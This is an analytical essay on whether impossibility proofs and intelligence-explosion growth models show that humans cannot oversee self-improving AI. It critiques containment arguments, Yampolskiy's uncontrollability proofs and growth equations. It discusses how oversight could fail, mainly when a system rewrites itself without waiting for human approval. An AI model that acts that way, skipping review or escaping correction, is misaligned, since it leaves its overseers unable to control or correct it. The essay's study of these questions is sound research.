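# Do formal arguments show that humans cannot oversee self-improving AI past some level of capability?

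## What the claim says and what would prove it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people examine what it does or is about to do, and can approve, correct or stop it. Several researchers argue that mathematics rules this out for an AI that keeps rewriting itself, once it has become capable enough. The idea of such a machine goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from the theory of computation that nobody can reliably confine a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) gathers arguments from several fields for the conclusion that advanced AI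 "cannot be fully controlled". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) offers theorems meant to show that no algorithm can certify a fully general AI as safe and keep it certified while it changes.

The sentence "humans cannot oversee self-improving AI" can mean three different things, and someone who proves one of them can easily end up claiming another. In the table, s is a system, p is a procedure that people could follow with whatever tools they have, and O(p, s) means "p succeeds in overseeing s". The signs ∀, ∃ and ¬ mean "for every", "there is" and "not".

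| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | No single procedure can oversee every possible system | ∀p ∃s ¬O(p, s) |
| Single-system | Some systems escape every procedure | ∃s ∀p ¬O(p, s) |
| Threshold | Every system above some level of capability c escapes every form of human oversight | ∃c ∀s (capability of s > c → ∀p ¬O(p, s)) |

The universal reading does not imply the single-system reading, although they differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Even if no key opens every lock in a city, each lock can still have a key. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the same point with an example from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

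The single-system reading also does not imply the threshold reading. A system that defeats every procedure might be unusual, or deliberately built to be opaque, while people can still check far more capable systems designed for checking. Its existence therefore does not establish a level c. The implications hold only in the other direction. If the threshold reading is true and at least one system above c is possible, then the single-system reading is true, which in turn implies the universal reading.

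Alfonseca and colleagues state their result as the universal reading, the weakest of the three. They write that "no single algorithm" can solve an arbitrary instance of the containment problem. The Max Planck Society's press release about their paper repeats "no single algorithm" in its text, but most readers will take its title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, as the threshold reading.

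### A rewrite that waits for approval

Suppose an AI system writes a new version of its own code, sends it to a team of engineers and waits for their answer. Writing the new version is called self-modification, whether the system edits itself or produces a separate program to replace it, and the new version is called its successor. Recursive self-improvement is a repeated process in which each successor is better than the version before it at producing the next one. A single rewrite that speeds up the system's translations from French is not recursive self-improvement.

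Oversight is the engineers' work of reading the code, running tests, and approving the rewrite, sending it back or refusing it. They can do this well and still make an occasional mistake. Complete control must be certain to hold in every case, so a team that lets through one bad rewrite in a billion does not have it. Containment means preventing the system from acting in the world whenever its action would do harm. The definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use also requires the strategy to let the system act when there is no reason to predict harm, so shutting the system down permanently would keep everyone safe but would not count as containment.

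*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) expresses the engineers' decision mathematically. At step n, the system proposes a change θₙ to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a "gate" accepts or rejects the change. The false acceptance rate δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a dangerous change, and the true positive rate is the probability that it accepts a beneficial one. Complete control requires δₙ = 0 at every step. A gate that rejects every change achieves this but also ends the self-improvement, so the question is how low a gate can keep the false acceptance rate while keeping the true positive rate high, and for how long.

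### Turing machines and the halting problem

Much of the impossibility literature rests on work that Alan Turing published in 1936–7. He imagined a device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The definition sets no limit on the length of the tape or the time a computation takes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains. This makes negative results strong, because if a Turing machine cannot compute something even with unlimited memory and time, no real computer can either.

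Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes a description of any other Turing machine and imitates it. A system that can do the same is Turing-complete, and ordinary programming languages all are. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can carry out anything that any step-by-step method can. (It is a thesis and has no proof, since "step-by-step method" is an informal notion.)

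The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt or run for ever. No program solves it. If a program H always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D would then do the opposite, looping for ever if H answers "halts" and stopping if H answers "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

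A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single program answers it correctly for every input. Researchers usually prove that a new question is undecidable by reduction. They show that a program able to answer it could be turned into one that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the question of whether a program will harm humans. Rice's theorem of 1953 shows that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable.

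None of this rules out predicting what particular programs will do. Alfonseca and colleagues write in their glossary that the halting result does not assert "that no program can be predicted to halt". CSER's example of a predictable program is one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

### What happened with the five-state machines

Small Turing machines give a sharper test, because people have tried to determine whether each one halts. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed the busy beaver game, which considers every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, started on a blank tape. S(n) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running machine that eventually halts. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because it would solve the halting problem, since any n-state machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never halt.

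Alfonseca and colleagues used the game to convey how hard containment must be. At the time nobody knew S(5), and researchers believed that about 40 remaining five-state machines would run for ever but could not prove it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. They enumerated 181,385,789 machines, established whether each one halts, and checked the whole argument in Coq, software that verifies formal proofs step by step. Programs called "deciders", each of which handles a large family of machines, settled all but thirteen. Those thirteen needed individual proofs, and one of them enters its final loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Every five-state machine can therefore be shown either to halt or to run for ever, although Turing's theorem still holds.

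This offers limited comfort because five-state machines are tiny, the problem took decades to solve, and the collaboration already knows of six-state machines whose behaviour it believes is mathematically hard to determine. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise conclude from Radó's proof that people may settle any given n, but the algorithm they need must become more complex without bound as n increases.

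Researchers have built a 748-state machine that comes closer to the single-system reading. It searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Gödel's nobody can prove that from ZF alone. This limit is relative to the axioms, because someone who accepts stronger ones can prove that the machine never stops. There is even a program that correctly answers whether the machine halts, since either "print yes" or "print no" is right, but people lack a proof within ZF of which one. The machine also has virtually no abilities, so something other than capability makes it hard to predict, and it doesn't support the threshold reading.

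### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that inspects a system and reports whether it has a stated safety property. A sound verifier never passes an unsafe system, and a complete one never rejects a safe system. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Where safety is undecidable, no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program, but a sound verifier is still possible if it can answer "unknown" for some programs. The collaboration that found S(5) wrote many programs of this kind. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN.

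The engineers in the example could likewise approve a rewrite only when it comes with a proof of safety that they can check. They would reject some safe rewrites. How many would depend on how the system is built, and CSER points out that programmers can write code to make verification easier. The engineers might still reject many safe rewrites if nobody designed the system with proofs in mind.

Recent papers extend the theorem against universal verifiers, but it still supports the same reading of the claim. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a base agent paired with a proposed modification and finds that no universal procedure can certify improvements. Gumbau Mezquita also requires the verifier to be tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of its input. He argues that no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and tractable.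 He grants that exhaustive search can certify a single fixed finite structure, and he writes that his result on self-modification does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Two senses of "impossible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for many years a proponent of provably safe AI, distinguished two senses of "impossible" in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008). The first is a "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms", and the second is "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense. He gives perpetual motion as an example of something people can prove impossible, because we understand gears well enough to show that no arrangement of them will produce it. Yampolskiy quotes the distinction and sets out to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense.

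Work on the busy beaver function S(n) has produced both a general impossibility proof and pessimistic judgments about particular cases. Radó proved that no program computes S(n) in general, and that result still holds. In 1963 he also called the situation for four-state machines "entirely hopeless at present", but twenty years later Allen Brady published the value of S(4). In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

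Yampolskiy reproduces Yudkowsky's account of what a proof about self-improving AI would have to show. It would have to show either that an AI cannot modify itself in a way that lets people know its goals will stay stable, with a low bound on the total probability of failure over many rounds of self-modification, or that nobody can tie its decisions to the intended consequences with the same reliability. Proving that the probability of failure cannot be zero would not be enough. Yudkowsky also warned that calling safe AI impossible generalises over every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. Such generality does not itself rule out a proof, since Turing's theorem covers every program anyone will ever write. But Turing had an exact definition of a program, and there is no agreed definition of that kind for "every form of human oversight".

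So an argument's conclusion depends mostly on its definitions and assumptions, including what it assumes about the AI, what it requires of the overseer, and whether it requires certainty. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and CSER replies that engineers could build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Judging every possible program is also a different task from judging a single proposed rewrite, with the right to refuse it when in doubt. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that their theorem leaves room, at best, for an arbitrarily small error rate. Yampolskiy answers that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake, but this is a judgement about risk and does not follow from a theorem.

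To prove that humans cannot oversee AI past some level of capability, an argument needs a measure of capability and a result that changes when that measure passes some value. Turing's proof contains no such measure. The closest thing is Turing-completeness, which ordinary programming languages already have and which does not increase as a system becomes more intelligent.

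## The intelligence explosion and the condition for runaway growth

The argument from an intelligence explosion starts with a measure of capability and, once someone writes it as an equation, it has a threshold too. That makes it a more promising basis for a limit on oversight than Turing's theorem. I. J. Good put it forward in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His reasoning runs as follows:

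1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

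The third step needs one addition, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*: if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine better than any that people can design is also better than that first one. The fourth step does not follow from the others, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little if each is smaller than the one before. Good gives no reason why they should not shrink.

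Good mentions control only in the proviso in the fifth step. He does not argue that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, or that it could not be. Most of his article covers other topics, such as memory, information retrieval and a theory of how groups of brain cells carry meaning. He opens it by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon, which he would be unlikely to write if he had proved it uncontrollable. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be a single such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He offers hopes and proposals about control but proves nothing about whether it is possible.

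### Chalmers's reconstruction

When Chalmers quotes Good's passage, he stops just before the proviso. He reconstructs the growth argument by itself and discusses how people might constrain such systems separately. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

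- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the first premise partly from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any foresight, so that people with foresight should be able to do it faster. For the second he relies on the fact that engineers can usually improve a program or a learning method once they have one that works. (He notes that this would not hold for every method. Better copies of a human brain, for example, would not necessarily be more intelligent.)

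The third premise is Good's argument, which Chalmers restates as an induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and every system can create a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. The induction is valid, but it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

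He also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might yield a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to only about 21%. Every machine in that series is better than its designer, yet there is no explosion, so Good's third step can be true while his fourth is false.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. A quantity that grows by 10% a generation grows without limit, but its logarithm rises by the same fixed amount each time, which is a smaller and smaller proportion of the total. Chalmers accepts that someone could always rescale the measure so that the argument fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence. He also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence and needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming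 ability, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. Similarly, an explosion in programming ability makes a system harder to oversee only if whatever makes systems hard to check rises with it. Chalmers regards the strength of such correlations as an open question.

### The growth equation

Chalmers counts generations, but an overseer also needs to know how long they take. The simplest model with time in it is

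dI/dt = c·I^r

where I is the system's capability, c sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback from present capability to further progress. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* attributes a single differential equation for the intelligence explosion to the economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors. Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, c·I^(r−1). When r is below 1, this rate falls as the system improves. When r is exactly 1 it stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth, and when r is above 1 the system's growth rate rises with every improvement.

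If capability starts at 1, the solution is I = e^(ct) for r = 1 and I = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1−r)) otherwise. With c = 0.1 a year, capability develops like this:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |

For r = 1.5, the solution simplifies to 1/(1 − t/20)². As t approaches year 20, the bracket approaches zero and capability goes to infinity.

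The equation has a threshold at r = 1, but r is the strength of a feedback, and the report's question is about a level of capability. A system that starts at one hundredth of the capability in the table still diverges if r is 1.5, at year 200, while a system that starts a million times higher than the table's never diverges if r is 0.5. Crossing r = 1 also need not cause sudden change, since the divergence is a century away when r is 1.1. A capability threshold would appear only if r itself depended on I, for example because returns rose sharply once AI systems could do every part of AI research. The equation doesn't imply such a dependence, so someone would have to establish it from evidence about research.

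The equation predicts infinite capability at year 20, which no physical machine can reach. It must therefore stop being true before then, because some input that it leaves out, such as energy, chips or time for experiments, runs short. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite growth, but he replies that human thinking is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so growth could end far above the human level and still count as an intelligence explosion. This is plausible, but we can't work out from the equation how far away those limits are.

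In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that capability cannot diverge unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. This condition is not apparent from the continuous equation. If each generation takes at least a day, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements give a finite result. Chalmers's example of a divergence meets the condition because its generations take two years, then one year, then six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

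Ord concludes that divergence is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever diverging. For example, if dI/dt = c·I·ln I and I starts above 1, the growth rate rises forever, but capability is finite on every date, so its graph never becomes vertical.

### Evidence on the returns to research

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mostly by comparing people. A small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, seems to lead to a large difference in what they design, in this case a computer versus nothing important. He therefore expects a 10% gain in intelligence to produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. The example shows that ability can matter a great deal at one step, but not that the effect stays as large over dozens of steps,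 each starting from a more advanced machine that may be harder to improve.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he finds that the thesis has been given only brief support. As evidence against it, he notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad assumes they did not, and concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware that supports it.

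This is a good objection to anyone who extrapolates from hardware. It is weaker against the claim that r > 1, because the number of transistors is only one input to a feedback loop, and a weak step in the loop can be offset by a strong one. There is also no agreed sense in which one computer could be 33 million times more intelligent than another, though Chalmers can't rely much on this point, since his own argument requires a scale on which intelligence has proportions. Chalmers had partly answered the objection about diminishing returns before Thorstad wrote, by arguing that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

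Economists have a broader reason for doubt, which is that ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found research effort rising and research productivity falling in a range of industries. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accepts this finding but argues that progress can still speed up in calendar time. More contributors can work in parallel, and shared methods and results save them from repeating one another's work. Progress accelerates if these gains outweigh the extra effort each improvement takes. Copies of an AI researcher would presumably be good at both, but researchers would still have to measure whether that is enough.

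Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress by improving software. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, based on estimates of how quickly past research effort has improved algorithms. Training a new system takes months and testing new algorithms often needs expensive experiments, but they find possible ways around both bottlenecks. Their evidence supports the possibility of runaway progress but doesn't establish that it will happen. Davidson and Houlden then built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but they say that both papers draw heavily on one earlier set of estimates, so the second paper does little to confirm the first.

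The most careful attempt so far to put a number on the threshold is that of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and answer that an explosion may not follow if returns diminish or the feedback meets a bottleneck. They distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Acceleration requires that

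(return to R&D) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level, so it doubles when researchers can reach that level with half the computing power.

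The return to R&D is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, so this term is 1. For the third term they use about 6.5, with capability defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They have almost no direct evidence on the second term, so they calculate how large it must be for the product of the three terms to exceed 1. The threshold is about 0.15, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1. To meet this condition, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

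Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% a point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

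This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If the first term uses that estimate and research effort still triples, the return to R&D rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again. In a 2026 note for the research organisation METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

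In a simpler case, AI systems do all the research and effective research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. The second and third terms then multiply to 1, so the outcome depends only on the return to R&D. The central estimate of that return is exactly at the threshold, so small errors in either growth rate would determine whether progress is predicted to accelerate or fizzle out.

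The condition may hold only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that depends on two algorithms whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI can improve only the second. If both start with an efficiency of 2, overall efficiency is 1. Improving the second algorithm can never raise overall efficiency above 2, because the first still needs as much compute as before. Growth would spurt and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the first algorithm.

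Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had largely ignored the intelligence explosion, but the subject has since become respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Forecasters still differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues report an August 2025 survey that asked whether growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple its pace by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) gave it 8%. By contrast, an AI Futures Project update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) has a title that places the explosion in 2027. These are all judgments about timing, and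 accepting even the earliest would not prove anything about whether humans can oversee self-improving AI.

### From fast growth to lost oversight

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had supplied the missing premise five years before Good's article. Wiener (1960) wrote that the slowness of human actions may nullify "our effective control of our machines". His example is a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit a wall. He argued that people may be able to criticise a machine in principle, but their criticism can come too late to matter.

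For self-improving AI, the premise is that people cannot review changes as fast as the system makes them, and that the system does not wait for the review. If reviewers can keep up, rapid growth does not defeat oversight, and if the system waits for them, a slow review slows the growth. Suppose that each version is 10% more capable than the last, and that engineers take a week to examine it, during which the system makes no further changes. Capability then rises about 142-fold in a year, and the engineers have reviewed every version. They might still misjudge some versions, but they can decide on each one before growth continues.

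If every successor has to wait at least a fixed time for approval, the generation time cannot approach zero, and by Ord's result capability cannot diverge. The infinite growth in the last column of the table is therefore possible only if nobody enforces such a wait. Anyone who cites that growth as proof that review is impossible is already assuming that the system does not wait for review.

The growth models do not represent human oversight. The equation dI/dt = c·I^r has no term for how long people take to check a change or for what happens when they reject it. Davidson and Houlden's main parameters are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the returns to having more researchers work in parallel. Cunningham and colleagues include people only as research labour, a shortage of which can slow progress. They mention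 the danger from misaligned AI only in their discussion of consequences, where they say that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. That worry is reasonable, but it does not follow from their equations, and it does not imply that there would be no time.

Chalmers's reconstruction leaves it out in another way. His defeaters include active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Engineers who withhold approval from a successor are also preventing it, so they count as a defeater. His conclusion is about what happens without defeaters, so it does not imply that their intervention would fail. He doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but this is his judgment, not a result of the induction. He thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is a motivational defeater, in which people or machines choose not to build the next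 system.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's feedback can run through a research organisation made up of AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers, as well as through a single program that rewrites its own code. People in such an organisation might approve each new version or only set the budget once a year, and the growth rate could be the same in either case. The paper therefore recommends that any claim about autonomous self-improvement specify how much humans are involved and at which points.

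Popular accounts often assert in a single clause that speed leads to lost control. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion that transforms civilisation "faster than humanity can understand or control". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says more cautiously that full recursive self-improvement "might increase" the risk of humans losing control, which makes monitoring more important. There are good reasons to fear that a system would not wait. Chalmers notes that financial, intellectual or military competition may lead developers to ignore constraints that slow them down. But this is a claim about how developers behave under pressure, so measuring r more accurately would not settle it.

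## Yampolskiy's argument that complete control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot control a superintelligence, regardless of how fast AI improves or whether developers wait for review. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he quotes Good's hope for a docile machine as an epigraph, then argues that nobody can fulfil it. In the 2022 journal version, he concludes that permanent control is impossible because "no such design is possible". This is the threshold reading of the claim, with the threshold just above human intelligence.

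Yampolskiy's proof addresses only complete control. He collects more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and condenses them into the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He then tries to show, for each of four types of control, that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". Even if the proof works, he needs a further premise to rule out oversight with occasional mistakes.

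### The worst case

Yampolskiy studies only the hardest variant of the problem, controlling a superintelligence that recursively improves itself. He writes that researchers in computational complexity and cryptography also concentrate on worst cases, because these give a lower bound on the resources a full solution needs. He adds that a method for controlling the hardest system would also work on easier ones, and that people will eventually have to face the hardest one anyway as technology advances.

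A proof that no method can control the hardest case leaves open whether easier cases can be controlled, even though a method for the hardest case would cover them too. Yampolskiy accepts this. His example of a fully controllable AI is a program that plays noughts and crosses, because engineers can verify its source code. He leaves everything between that program and a self-improving superintelligence to future work. That includes finding "clear boundaries" between controllable and uncontrollable systems, and a capability threshold would be one such boundary.

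Cryptography is also an awkward precedent. A cipher is useful only if nearly every message encrypted with it is hard to read, but a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in almost all others. Similarly, a worst-case result about superintelligence would show only that some design defeats control, but Yampolskiy concludes that every design does.

### Four types of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes the four types by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

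- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and pulls in at the first rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

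The list runs from a car that leaves the decisions to its passenger to one that makes them all itself. It classifies how a machine can respond to people's wishes, not forms of oversight. None of the four types covers a car that announces where it means to stop and waits for the passenger to agree, yet engineers who review a rewrite oversee it in this way. Later in the paper, Yampolskiy writes that being in control means having "the final say in what the system does or doesn't do". That is much closer to oversight, but his proof does not examine it. He also quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton's complaint that impossibility proofs are often careless about which methods they cover, and this complaint applies to his own proof.

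### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Suppose someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order demanded. Either way it has failed to follow an order, so he calls it uncontrolled.

Formally, let o be the order "do not comply with o". An AI complies with o if and only if it does not comply with o, which is a contradiction. So if orders can refer to themselves, no agent can comply with every order that people can put into words.

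The proviso matters because if "Disobey!" refers to the next order, the AI can comply by ignoring that order, and there is no paradox. Yampolskiy suggests in a footnote that "disobey my orders" would work equally well, but it does not if the passenger has given any other order. The AI can then stop the car as requested, which disobeys the order to disobey everything, without contradiction. The order to disobey everything is merely impossible to carry out, like an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which he explicitly distinguishes from the paradox.

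If explicit control means carrying out every order to the letter, a request for a four-sided triangle already defeats it, and Yampolskiy's comparison with Gödel's theorem adds nothing. It is hard to see what users lose if a system answers "I cannot do that" both to this request and to his order "Disobey!", but still brakes whenever someone says "stop". Ordinary command-line programs similarly run the commands they recognise and return an error message for the rest.

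The paradox applies to a butler or a short program that reads commands as much as to a superintelligence, so it doesn't identify a level of capability past which control fails. Yampolskiy mentions that writers have described similar puzzles about genies and servants. He and Mario Brcic later wrote in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) that the proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for an agent that tries to control itself. This suggests that the definition of control is wrong, since people who cannot follow the order "disobey" when they give it to themselves can still decide to do ordinary things, such as get up in the morning.

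Brcic and Yampolskiy call the result counter-intuitive and ask for a better formal account of explicit control. Their table of theorems lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". They also write that implicit, aligned and delegated control need more research, although Yampolskiy claims in the 2022 paper to have dealt with all four types.

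### Delegated control and extrapolated humanity

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is mostly about one proposal, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Under this plan, a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up together for longer, and would then act on the answer. Yampolskiy argues that present humanity would not accept the values of this extrapolated humanity if they arrived suddenly, so the AI would have to alter or replace the people who exist now. The extrapolated humanity might also adopt antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and die out.

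Yampolskiy's subscripts are only labels. He does not define a process that turns one humanity into the other, so he cannot derive anything from them. They do reflect a serious worry, since people might reasonably object to being ruled by the wishes of their hypothetical descendants. But that worry applies to only one plan, and the car that stops at the gym does not follow it. The car acts on its own guess about the passenger's health, not on the wishes of an extrapolated humanity.

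To extend his argument to other plans, Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because an adviser with the same values "would not be very useful". This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to live, and the doctor is still useful because she knows which drug to prescribe.

Part of Yampolskiy's conclusion is true by definition, because people do not oversee a system if it makes every decision and nobody can revoke its authority. This applies to a superintelligence, but also to a mediocre trustee with an irrevocable mandate. Yampolskiy says that losing control in this way need not be a catastrophe, and he compares it to the position of babies, whose parents look after them without taking orders from them.

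Oversight depends on whether people can delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back. Yampolskiy fairly criticizes Yudkowsky for expecting the programmers to eventually make a last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion". Yampolskiy wants an "undo" button. People who could press such a button, and who understood enough to know when to press it, would still oversee a system that made all the everyday decisions.

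### The types in between

Yampolskiy discusses implicit and aligned control only briefly, describing them as intermediates between the two extremes that each trade control against safety "but without guaranteeing either". He concludes that humanity can be protected or respected, but not both.

Even if both extremes fail, the types of control between them may still work. Yampolskiy would have to show that every mixture of control and safety falls short, and by how much, since a tiny shortfall might be acceptable. This gap in the argument matters because developers of AI assistants usually aim for the middle range, where a system interprets requests sensibly and still follows them.

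Readers noticed this when *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, summarized the paper on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that the three had given no support for the claim that nothing between the extremes could work. The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors thought the summary dwelt on some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of theorems from other fields.

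A figure in the paper shows human control falling and machine autonomy rising as capability increases. The figure doesn't establish a capability threshold, such as the point where control and autonomy balance, because Yampolskiy gives no equations or measurements for the curves. He also gives no common unit for control and autonomy, so stretching either scale would move the balance point.

The figure also assumes that autonomy rises with capability, but engineers can set the two separately. They could restrict a highly capable system to submitting proposals for approval, or give a crude script unrestricted access to a bank's accounts. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy reproduces the figure for general readers and calls an equilibrium between control and autonomy the best chance of protecting humanity. In the journal paper, he writes that a system at such an equilibrium could be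 very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk". People might well be overseeing such a system without having complete control of it.

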